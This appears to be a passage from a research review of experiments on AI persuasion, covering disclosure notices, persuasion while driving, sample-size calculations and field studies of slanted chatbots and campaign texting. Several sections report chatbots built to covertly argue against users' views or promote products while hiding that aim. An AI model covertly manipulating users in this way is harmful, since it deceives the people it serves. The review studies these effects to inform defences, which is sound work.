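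On average, the message moved people 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label (0.1 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The label may have been partly an endorsement, since it described the author as an "expert" AI model. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the label also described the model as trained in US policy. A plain label might have made people more sceptical.

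Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a plain AI label in July 2026. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no notice. Another third saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. EU law now requires roughly this kind of notice for chatbots. The notice had no meaningful effect on persuasion. Attitudes moved 13.1 points with it and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out a true difference of more than 3.7 points.

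One explanation is that people learned nothing new from the notice, since almost everyone in the group without one also knew that they were talking to an AI. But this can't fully explain Gallegos and colleagues' result. Without a label, only 31% of their participants thought an AI had written the message, so the label must have been news to many people, yet it made no difference. Perhaps this is because people can know that an AI wrote an argument without knowing what is wrong with it.

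### Notices that say what the AI is doing

The remaining third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it wasn't supposed to admit this. The card also quoted the instructions. These participants' attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much.

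These participants reported arguing back in their heads more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave the chat sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages. The researchers can't say which part of the card mattered. All the participants knew that the chatbot represented a campaign, so they could have guessed that it was meant to persuade them. Perhaps the secrecy bothered them more than the aim. Some may also have changed their minds but not wanted to admit it after reading that the chatbot would try to change them. Measuring behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition, would be less affected by this problem.

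In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) compared warnings in their experiment on economic questions. A warning that AI systems may still be biased and are better treated as helpful tools than as the final word on contested issues had no detectable effect. A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against the participant's own party reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version, which added facts and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI to the opposing party, reduced persuasion by 28%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%.

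After the strongest warning, participants wrote and argued more, without becoming more dismissive. This suggests the warning worked by prompting objections, much as the card in the UK trial seems to have done.

But a warning that reduces persuasion doesn't necessarily help the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the view held by most academic economists, so the people who resisted it were more likely to keep a belief that most economists consider mistaken. A useful warning would make people more resistant to misleading arguments than to sound ones. Researchers could test for this by trying each warning with both an honest AI and a slanted one.

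### What separates the notices that worked

| Notice | What it told users | When they saw it | Effect on persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | An expert AI wrote this | With the message | None detected | Gallegos and colleagues |
| AI identity | You are talking to an AI | Before and during the chat | None of any size that matters | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Persuasive intent | This AI is instructed to win you over to a named position | Before and during the chat | Cut by about half | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
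| General bias warning | AI systems may be biased | Before the chat | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| Party-specific warning | This AI leans against your party | Before the chat | Cut by 23% or 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| "Sponsored" label and warning | The chatbot is promoting these books | Before and during shopping | 5.7 pp lower, possibly chance | Salvi and colleagues |

The notices that clearly worked described which way the AI leaned and gave people a reason to distrust it. Notices that only disclosed that people were dealing with an AI, or that AI can be biased, had no measurable effect.

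The bookshop labels seem to be an exception, since they showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, but this is uncertain for two reasons. First, the persuasive chatbot's effect was 41.2 points over the 20% baseline, and the labels reduced it by 5.7 points, or about 14%, but the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 15.2 points, or 37%. The labels may have worked as well, in relative terms, as the warnings about party bias. Second, the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison assumes the two groups of recruits were alike.

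If the labels really are weaker, one reason may be that readers had no opinions of their own about the books. Someone who hears that a chatbot leans against her party can fall back on her own views, but a reader choosing between five unfamiliar novels depends on the chatbot's descriptions, and she can't learn from the label what is good about the four books the chatbot undersold. The warnings that failed in the co-writing experiment had a similar weakness. A sponsored book may also be a good choice, so ignoring the label isn't necessarily a mistake.

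Readers with labels were just as likely as the others to give up their book once the researchers had explained the experiment (a fall of 5.0 points). They evidently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, or came to feel differently about what they already knew.

There is less evidence on when to show the notice. In all three disclosure trials, people saw it before or alongside the persuasion, and none of the researchers varied the timing. A notice beforehand gives people a chance to argue back, but they may have forgotten it by the time the AI says anything slanted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem by keeping their banner on the screen, though they warn that people may get used to such notices and stop responding to them.

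The trials also made sure that people paid attention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the card on the screen for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI-identity notice remembered it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, between 76% and 80% correctly recalled which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. So a notice can fail even when people read it. Tang and colleagues' small link failed at an earlier stage, because about half of the users never saw it while busy with their tasks.

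None of these trials gave a notice about persuasive intent to people who were using the AI for something else. The teacher might well skip a card that delays her letter, and the driver would hear a spoken notice only once, perhaps while changing lanes. Researchers could give people a writing task with a slanted assistant and randomly assign both what the notice says and whether they must read it before starting. Comparing the attitudes of everyone assigned to each notice, including those who missed it, would show how much it protects users in practice. If a notice failed, a recall question at the end would show whether people had missed it or had read it and been persuaded anyway.

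## How to test persuasion under divided attention

To find out whether distraction changes how far an AI persuades people, researchers would have to give a random half of users a second activity, have the AI argue a case to everyone, and compare how far the two groups' views moved. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this, although separate studies have measured how much attention drivers need to talk to an AI and how far spoken AI persuades people who have nothing else to do.

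### The closest experiments

The nearest experiment is in *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself but might need the driver to take over. While it drove, drivers could read tweets, type a message, drink water or fetch something from the back seat. GPT-4 received data about the road and the driver's eye movements. When the driver seemed too distracted for the conditions, it gave friendly advice to pay attention. Each driver spent 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 minutes with ordinary spoken warnings, such as "Construction zone approaching".

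Among the 36 drivers in the analysis, the average total number of side activities over the four stretches of road was 15.1 with the assistant and 18.6 with the warnings. But on the most dangerous stretch, the average was higher with the assistant (3.1 against 1.7).

All the drivers were free to multitask, so the experiment can't show whether multitasking made them easier or harder to persuade. Xiang and colleagues also don't mention varying the order of the two sessions. If the warnings always came first, drivers may simply have grown bored with the side activities by the second session. The AI was also trying to change the side activities themselves, which is quite different from arguing about a ballot measure while someone drives.

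Other experiments have tested spoken persuasion without a second activity. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism. The model argued for one side, the other, or neither, and people's views moved towards whichever side it took. *Is voice really persuasive?* compared text and voice assistants in an online experiment with 450 people and proposed cognitive load as one reason the two might differ in persuasiveness.

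In the thesis *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, Glinkowski (2026) gave AI personas extra tasks before asking them for judgements about AI-generated misinformation. Glinkowski warns against treating the results as evidence about real people.

### Drivers talking to Gemini Live

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from a January 2026 study by Monk and colleagues. They recruited 32 regular users of voice assistants, excluded six, and had the other 26 drive on public roads in Maryland while doing five activities.

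The easiest activity was following directions on the car's screen, which stayed on during the other activities. Drivers also made hands-free phone calls, asked Gemini Live single questions, and had longer conversations with it. The hardest activity was a memory test called operation span. An experimenter read out an equation such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", the driver said whether it was true, and the experimenter gave her a short word to remember. After two to five rounds, she repeated the words in order.

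The researchers measured load with the detection response task. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and she pressed a switch on her finger when she felt it. Pressing too late or not at all counted as a miss. The idea is that someone with little attention to spare will miss more vibrations. The drivers also wore glasses that tracked when they looked at the car's screen.

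| Activity while driving | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Median rating of mental effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 1.0 |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 1.0 |
| Gemini Live, single question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 1.0 |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 1.0 |
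| Operation span | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 4.5 |

The drivers rated Gemini Live once for both kinds of use, so its two rows share a rating.

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call and clearly more than following directions. Longer conversations were less demanding than the memory test, but the difference between single questions and the memory test could be due to chance. Google funded the study and helped plan it, and two of the five authors work there.

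The average glance was well below two seconds, the limit in US government guidelines. Total looking time is harder to compare because the activities lasted different lengths of time. Asking a single question had the lowest total but took only about 35 seconds, so drivers were looking at the screen for about 16% of that time. They looked at it for about 8% of the time during the longer conversations and 5% while following directions. Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini, which may explain why they spent a larger share of short exchanges looking at it.

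Drivers didn't miss more vibrations as a conversation went on, at least for the first 14 turns or six minutes. But they could end these conversations when they liked, so the longest ones may have come from drivers who found talking easy.

The study shows how much talking distracts people from other things, but a persuasion experiment has to measure how much driving distracts them from listening. A driver who misses 43% of the vibrations on her collarbone might be following Gemini closely, or she might be struggling with both tasks. To find out which, researchers would need to have some people talk to Gemini in a parked car and test what everyone remembered of the conversation.

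### Ways to measure load

The detection response task picks up large differences in load better than small ones. Monk and colleagues note that it separated the easiest activity from the hardest but was less sensitive to differences among those in between. Responding to the vibrations is also a task in itself, so in a persuasion experiment even people given no second activity would not have their full attention on the AI. Researchers could avoid this by using the vibrations only in a pilot study, to check that the second activity is demanding enough.

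Another measure of load is how well people perform the second activity, which doesn't require them to wear extra equipment. But good performance doesn't prove that the load is low, because drivers can compensate by slowing down or leaving more space. Talking can also improve performance. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people drove more steadily with a ChatGPT-based assistant than in two other conditions. Some of them asked it about the drive, for example whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead, so the conversation and the driving weren't always competing.

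Rating scales take less work. The best known, NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. But ratings can easily miss moderate load. Drivers in Monk and colleagues' study gave the same median rating for mental effort to using Gemini and to following directions, yet they missed about 50% more vibrations while using Gemini. The ratings mirrored the objective measures only for the memory test, although the paper describes them as doing so overall.

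A high rating of mental demand can also mean that someone was trying hard. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked people to remember details from a demanding dialogue with a chatbot. Those who remembered more reported slightly more mental demand, but the correlation was only 0.105, which means the two measures share about 1% of their variation.

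Researchers can also estimate load from the conversation. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 finance professionals value a company with help from GPT-4o. They broke the task into subtasks, mapped how financial concepts relate, and used both to give each message two scores. One estimated the difficulty of the task, and the other the extra effort that comes from poorly organised information, such as an unprompted change of subject. Higher scores for extra effort were associated with worse work, and this link was about three times as strong as the one for task difficulty.

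This method shows how load changes from one message to the next, which a questionnaire at the end can't do, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. But Lepine and colleagues call their scores proxies for load, and researchers would have to rebuild the map for each new subject. The bigger problem for studying divided attention is that a log contains only the conversation. If the driver pauses for ten seconds, researchers can't tell from the log whether she was thinking about the toll or merging onto a motorway.

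Physiological signals are hard to interpret too. Xiang and colleagues took smaller changes in pupil size as a sign of lower load, but pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly on a road. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) recorded pupil size and heart rate while a chatbot argued with 24 people in virtual reality headsets, and treated both signals as ambiguous.

Each measure has different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use ratings and second-task performance for all participants and compare the timing of both with the conversation log.

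### Building the missing experiment

The design below combines methods that researchers have used separately, but nobody seems to have tried them all together.

Suppose researchers want to know whether driving changes how persuasive a voice assistant is about a new road toll. A few weeks before the experiment, they survey participants' attitudes to the toll and to several unrelated issues, so that the toll doesn't stand out.

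Researchers then randomly assign half of the participants to drive in a simulator and the other half to sit in it while it is parked. *Multitasking with Alexa* (2019) notes that noisy speech is a major source of load in listening tasks, so the parked group should hear the same engine and traffic noise. Otherwise, drivers might be less persuaded because they couldn't hear the AI.

The driving has to matter to participants. A crash in a simulator has no real consequences, so people could ignore the road and listen to the assistant. Paying a bonus for safe driving would make this less likely. If the budget allows, researchers should test both light and heavy traffic, since their effects could differ.

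Researchers then randomly split each half into three groups. One talks to a neutral AI, one to an AI that gives weak arguments for the toll, and one to an AI that gives strong arguments. Comparing weak and strong arguments tests whether distraction narrows the gap in how much they persuade, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Researchers can pretest the arguments on people who are paying attention. The two sets should have the same length and number of claims, so that the weak version isn't also the shorter one.

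The result depends partly on what the neutral AI talks about. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how discussing policies with an AI changes people's views, the control group chatted with the AI about travel. This controls for the effect of talking to an AI, but not for the effect of thinking about the policy. Frantzi and colleagues' control group instead talked with an AI that took no side. For the toll, an AI that explains how tolls work without taking a side would be the better comparison, because its explanations can be about as long and as hard to follow as the arguments.

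#### How much people hear

Driving may make a conversation shorter as well as harder to follow. If drivers ask fewer questions, they will hear fewer arguments, so a difference in persuasion could come from hearing fewer arguments or from following them less well.

To isolate the effect of attention, researchers can fix what the assistant says. For example, it could give everyone the same six arguments in the same order, pausing briefly after each for a reply. This makes the conversation less natural, and the assistant can't answer objections very well. Researchers can instead let conversations run freely and record the number of turns, the words each side speaks, and any reply the driver cuts short. This measures the overall effect of driving, including its effect on how long people talk.

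With enough participants, it is best to randomly assign people to either conversations of a fixed length or conversations they can end when they like. Researchers shouldn't try to estimate the fixed-length result by adjusting the free conversations for length afterwards, because drivers who keep talking for ten turns may be more interested in tolls, or better at driving, than parked people who do the same.

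Scheduling the arguments makes the comparison cleaner but probably distracts people more than ordinary use would. Monk and colleagues, for example, told drivers when to talk to Gemini, whereas people normally wait for an easy stretch of road.

#### What to measure, and when

Researchers should ask all the questions after the car has stopped, so that drivers don't answer them while distracted. They should first ask about attitudes to the toll, then ask drivers to do something that takes some effort, such as signing a real petition, as in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

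Next, participants write down whatever they remember thinking during the conversation, and judges count the objections without knowing which group each person was in. This measures counterarguing, though drivers may have forgotten some of their objections by then. The comprehension quiz that follows should mix claims the assistant made with plausible ones it didn't, since people who say yes to everything would otherwise look attentive. Both tasks have to come after the attitude questions because they remind people of the arguments. Workload ratings and questions about whether participants noticed the assistant trying to persuade them can go last.

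Measuring persuasion requires measuring people's attitudes, not just asking how persuasive they found the AI. In half of Wei and colleagues' conversations, the chatbot received participants' heart-rate and pupil data. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After they were told, the difference was 0.33 points. Their attitudes showed no clear change of the same kind, although 24 people are too few to rule one out.

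Researchers can ask participants about the toll again a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar follow-up in their political experiments. Distraction might increase persuasion on the day but leave people less persuaded after a month, if those who thought less about the arguments return to their old views sooner.

### Why persuasion and distraction must vary together

The quantity of interest is the difference that driving makes to the effect of the persuasive AI. Statisticians call this an interaction. If M is the average attitude in a group,

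Interaction = (M_driving, persuasive − M_driving, neutral) − (M_parked, persuasive − M_parked, neutral)

These invented averages, on a 0–100 scale of support for the toll, show why all four groups are necessary. The example uses only one set of arguments for simplicity.

| | Neutral AI | Persuasive AI | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 50.0 | 58.0 | +8.0 |
| Driving | 52.5 | 58.0 | +5.5 |

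The persuasive AI raised support for a toll by 8 points among parked participants but only 5.5 among drivers, so the interaction is −2.5 points, or −0.10 SD with an SD of 25. Without the neutral AI for comparison, researchers would have missed this difference, because both groups averaged 58 with the persuasive AI. The averages matched because sitting in simulated traffic slightly increased support for the toll even when nobody argued for it.

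Researchers analyze the effect of argument strength in the same way. They subtract the weak-argument average from the strong-argument average among drivers, do the same for parked participants, and compare the two differences.

A common mistake is to test persuasion separately in each attention condition and compare the p-values. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior*, Pilli and Nallur had people choose between two college jobs after an easy or a demanding dialogue with a chatbot. When the chatbot described College A, rather than College B, as the person's current employer, the share choosing College A rose from 53% to 70% after the easy dialogue and from 57% to 71% after the demanding one. The rise was slightly smaller after the demanding dialogue, but its p-value was 0.001, against 0.041 for the easy one. Comparing the p-values could therefore mislead readers into concluding that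 load made people more attached to their current job.

But in the raw percentages, the rise was slightly smaller after the demanding dialogue (14 points against 17). The 95% confidence interval for the interaction, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about −27 to +22 points. Pilli and Nallur found no significant interaction and concluded that load hadn't affected the bias. Their other 2026 paper, on predicting biased decisions, reports that load did strengthen it. Both papers link to the same experiment code, so the two conclusions may rest on much of the same data. The interval is wide enough to be compatible with either conclusion.

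### How many participants it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a simple difference of d standard deviations between two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 2 is there because the estimate involves two averages, each with its own random error.

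An interaction involves four averages, so the 2 becomes a 4:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

Detecting an interaction of 0.10 SD therefore requires about 3,140 people in each group. If attitudes before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier attitudes multiplies the number needed by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which reduces it to about 1,130.

| Interaction | People per group | With prior attitudes (r = 0.8) | Total for four groups, with prior attitudes |
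|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3,140 | 1,130 | 4,520 |
| 0.20 SD | 785 | 283 | 1,132 |
| 0.30 SD | 349 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.40 SD | 196 | 71 | 284 |

The full design has six groups, so it would need about 6,780 people to detect an interaction of 0.10 SD, even with the adjustment.

These numbers are large because an interaction is usually smaller than the effect it modifies. Suppose an AI shifts attitudes by 0.20 SD when people pay full attention, and driving halves that shift. Without the adjustment, detecting the original effect takes 785 people in two groups, while detecting that driving halved it takes 12,560 people in four groups, 16 times as many.

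Existing studies of load are much smaller than this. Pilli and Nallur planned for about 42 people per condition, which is reasonable for a medium-sized simple effect. With 42 people per group and no adjustment, the toll experiment would reliably detect only interactions of at least 0.86 SD, about twice the total effect of the most persuasive writing assistants.

The correlation of 0.8 may also be optimistic. It could be closer to 0.6 if the first survey takes place weeks earlier or people have no settled view of the toll, and detecting an interaction of 0.10 SD would then require about 2,010 people per group. The petition has no earlier signature to adjust for, so detecting an interaction of 0.10 SD, which is 5 percentage points when about half of people sign, would require the full 3,140 per group.

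The interaction would be even harder to detect at follow-up. If 40% of the effects remain after a month, an interaction of 0.10 SD will have shrunk to 0.04 SD. Detecting that would take about 7,100 people per group, even with the adjustment and no dropout. A follow-up of realistic size could measure how much persuasion remains overall, but probably not whether it fades faster in drivers.

Laboratories are unlikely to put 4,520 people through a driving simulator, so researchers could run the main experiment online, with participants talking to the AI while playing a simple driving game in their browser. They could use a real simulator to check how demanding the game is. They could start with a very persuasive AI and a demanding second task, since a larger persuasive effect leaves room for a larger interaction.

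Each person can also have several conversations on different topics, as Wei and colleagues' participants did. This removes some of the variation between people, but participants are more likely to guess the study's purpose by the second conversation. Wei and colleagues also couldn't randomise when participants learned about the sensing, because people can't unlearn something, so they couldn't separate the effect of knowing about it from the effect of session order. A driving study can avoid this problem by having half of the participants drive first and half drive last.

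### Attention checks remove the people under study

Online experiments often exclude people who fail an attention check, such as a question about what they have just read. In the toll experiment, this would remove the people most distracted by the driving.

Suppose an AI assistant moves people by 8 points if they follow the conversation and has no effect on the rest. With the car parked, 5% of participants fail a question about what the assistant said, and 30% fail while driving. The average effect across all participants is 7.6 points when parked (0.95 × 8) and 5.6 when driving (0.70 × 8), so driving reduces persuasion by 2 points. If the researchers exclude everyone who failed, the effect is 8 points in both conditions, and driving seems to make no difference.

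The exclusions also undo the random assignment. The drivers who pass are probably better at doing two things at once than the parked participants who pass, and they may differ in age or in their opinions of tolls.

Less obvious rules can have the same result. Wei and colleagues gave participants 50 seconds to answer each message and ended the session after three timeouts. A driver in heavy traffic could easily run out of time. In Monk and colleagues' study, the experimenter paused the conversation when something unexpected happened on the road. That was right for safety, but it meant drivers weren't talking to Gemini during the most demanding moments. In a simulator, the assistant can safely keep talking through those moments.

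Researchers still need to screen out bots and people who click through without reading. They can do this before random assignment, for example with a question in the first survey and a test of the participant's microphone and headphones. Nobody has started driving yet, so the check can't remove more people from one group than from another. After assignment, everyone stays in the main analysis, and failing to remember what the assistant said counts as a result of the experiment.

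## Field experiments and evidence from ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers gave the AI an occasion to persuade. In ordinary use, whether it gets one depends on the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet formulas may go months without mentioning the minimum wage, and a chatbot that argues about it only when it comes up will have no chance to change her mind.

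### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

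Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

With three equal groups of about 1,050 people and no dropouts, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 0.085 SD, or 0.05 SD after adjusting for earlier attitudes that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones. Both are larger than the estimated covert effect of 0.034 SD, so the covert persuasion may have had no effect. Even at the upper end of the wider margin, about 0.12 SD, the covert effect would be only a third of the effect of the overt conversation, so we can be much surer that it was smaller than the overt effect than we can be of its exact size.

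Any study this long also risks losing participants unevenly. If a chatbot keeps contradicting people and the most stubborn of them quit, those who stay will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Researchers can reduce this bias by surveying everyone at the end, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

### A strong effect on a few users, or a weak effect on all

The covert figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over users who discussed the policy often and any who never mentioned it:

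Intention-to-treat effect = share of users exposed × average effect on those users

The covert effect is about 9% of the overt one (0.034 / 0.36). We would see this ratio if one user in eleven discussed the policy and the chatbot moved those users as far as an overt conversation would have, or if every user discussed it and the chatbot barely moved any of them.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Average effect on those users | Average effect on everyone |
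|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 0.36 SD | 0.034 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD | 0.034 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD |

If the first row is right, the covert arguments were as strong as open persuasion, and the topic just rarely came up. Slanting answers on a subject that people ask about every week could then have a much larger effect. If the last row is right, choosing a more popular subject wouldn't increase the effect much. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because an AI has less room to argue in a few slanted sentences than in a whole conversation.

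Researchers can tell these cases apart only with logs of the conversations. But comparing users who discussed the policy with everyone else would repeat the mistake of comparing writers who paused with fast typists, since people who bring up economic policy probably differ from people who don't.

Researchers can avoid this problem by having the slanted chatbot wait for the user to raise the policy. It then behaves the same as the unmodified chatbot until she does, so the same kinds of people should raise the policy in both groups. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups using only the users who raised it at least once. They shouldn't match users on how long they discussed it, because an argumentative chatbot might prolong the discussion or cut it short.

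This comparison would be less precise. If a tenth of users raised the policy, each group would have only about 105 such users, and the margin of error would be 0.27 SD, or 0.16 SD with the adjustment for earlier attitudes. The comparison could detect an effect as large as the overt conversation's, but not one of 0.1 SD.

Timing also affects this estimate. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks with the chatbot, whereas a user might have discussed the policy with the covert chatbot in week two and half forgotten it by the end. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the covert effects had faded that much by the final survey, a discussion that was originally as persuasive as the overt conversation would contribute only 0.144 SD, and nearly one user in four would have to have had such a discussion to produce the total of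 0.034 SD.

### What this implies for politics

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The 21-point effect depends on voters having that conversation. Someone who secretly slanted a chatbot could expect something closer to the 1-point effect from people who use it for other things.

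The experiment supports this conclusion fairly well for the one policy and one chatbot it tested. It even made persuasion easier in one respect, since people who disagree with an AI have more room to move towards its position. But how often a policy comes up depends on the news, and people might well ask about a candidate or a ballot measure more often in the week before a vote.

The chatbot also discussed its topic only after users brought it up. A chatbot could instead introduce the policy unprompted, as Tang and colleagues' chatbot did with products about eight times per conversation. This would increase exposure, but more users would probably notice.

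A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Six leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and 1% of that is about 1.2 million people. A real campaign using Kalla's chatbot would gain fewer supporters than that, because the chatbot argued against whatever each user believed and so pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A campaign for the policy could gain support only from users who didn't already back it.

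The result has little bearing on cases where the AI steers the task the user came to do. In the bookshop study by Salvi and colleagues, for example, the chatbot didn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. This advice changed how their inflation expectations translated into planned and actual spending. It had little effect on their uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of economics, so a survey of economic beliefs alone would have missed most of the AI's influence.

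The researchers assigned these conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how often people ask an AI about their budgets unprompted. But people who do ask are seeking advice on a decision they have to make anyway, whereas people in Kalla's study didn't have to make a decision about the economic policy.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must receive a message before they can accept it. McGuire's formula has the same structure, but in this framework the first step also includes getting the voter to open the conversation.

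Experiments with assigned conversations mostly measure the second step. In one set of experiments, chatbots from early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On immigration, both raised support for in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points the same day and 5 points about a month later. The researchers then used the 5-point effect to estimate the cost of persuading one voter by each method.

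For the video, the researchers assumed a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, at a cost of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than participants in a study, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

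For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that the full 5-point effect would persist. The last column of the table is a recalculation using the experts' median of 14% for every method.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | If 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Facebook's owner, Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
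| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The chatbot looks cheaper in the published figures only because the researchers assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect while the video would lose 99% of its effect. If both lose the same share, the video is roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and they found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with it than people on Prolific.

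Using 14% for the chatbot may understate its effect. The experts were estimating the effect of an advertisement that people have to sit through, and someone who chooses to open a conversation may pay more attention. Chatbots have also improved since then. Even so, a $2.39 conversation would need a lasting effect of about 33 percentage points to match the video at $7 per voter. In the same researchers' 2026 experiments, newer chatbots averaged 20.3 points on the same policy, even when measured immediately after the conversation.

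Getting people to talk to the chatbot was the larger problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote it at least two messages. If the chatbot persuaded 5% of those 73, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 percentage points, close to the effect the researchers assumed for the video.

### Campaign texts

During the 2026 midterms, US campaigns tried a cheaper way of starting conversations, using software to text voters and an AI to chat with anyone who answered. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that its more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. One congressional candidate's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a back-and-forth exchange with the AI.

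A partner at Vector Political said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. This is weak evidence that they were attentive for the whole hour, because the firm sells the service and an hour of texting may include long gaps.

If each conversation at Vector Political had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in the cost estimates, the average effect would be about 0.06 points per text (5 × 1.2%). The true figure could be lower, since people who reply to a campaign may already support it.

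The texts may also affect the other 99%, who ignored them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures attitude change among people who are made to see the message, not whether people consider AI outreach legitimate. If a text put off just one in a thousand of the people who ignored it, the campaign would lose more votes than it gained from the conversations. To detect this, researchers would have to compare everyone the campaign texted with a random group it didn't text.

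Low reply rates support Kalla's point about overt persuasion, but they also make covert persuasion look less weak by comparison. If an overt conversation has an effect of 21 points and 1.2% of people agree to one, the average effect is 0.25 points per text. Kalla's covert chatbot had an estimated effect of 1 point across all its users, because nobody had to agree to be persuaded. The comparison is rough, since the covert effect may be zero, and the chatbot had eight weeks to persuade people, while the campaign only sent a text.

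### What an unmodified chatbot says about an election

An experiment that adds a slant to a chatbot doesn't show whether the unmodified chatbot also influences people. Researchers can start to study that with an audit, in which they ask a commercial chatbot a fixed set of questions and rate the answers.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy around the 2026 midterms. The researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the election and 167 about a week after it. A browser extension put the same questions to each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Asking twice helps distinguish personalisation from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI models then rated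 how far each answer favoured one party.

ChatGPT rarely told people how to vote. Before the election, participants said which issue they cared about and asked whom to choose, and ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers. After the election, participants asked whom they should have chosen, and it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), most of which favoured Democrats.

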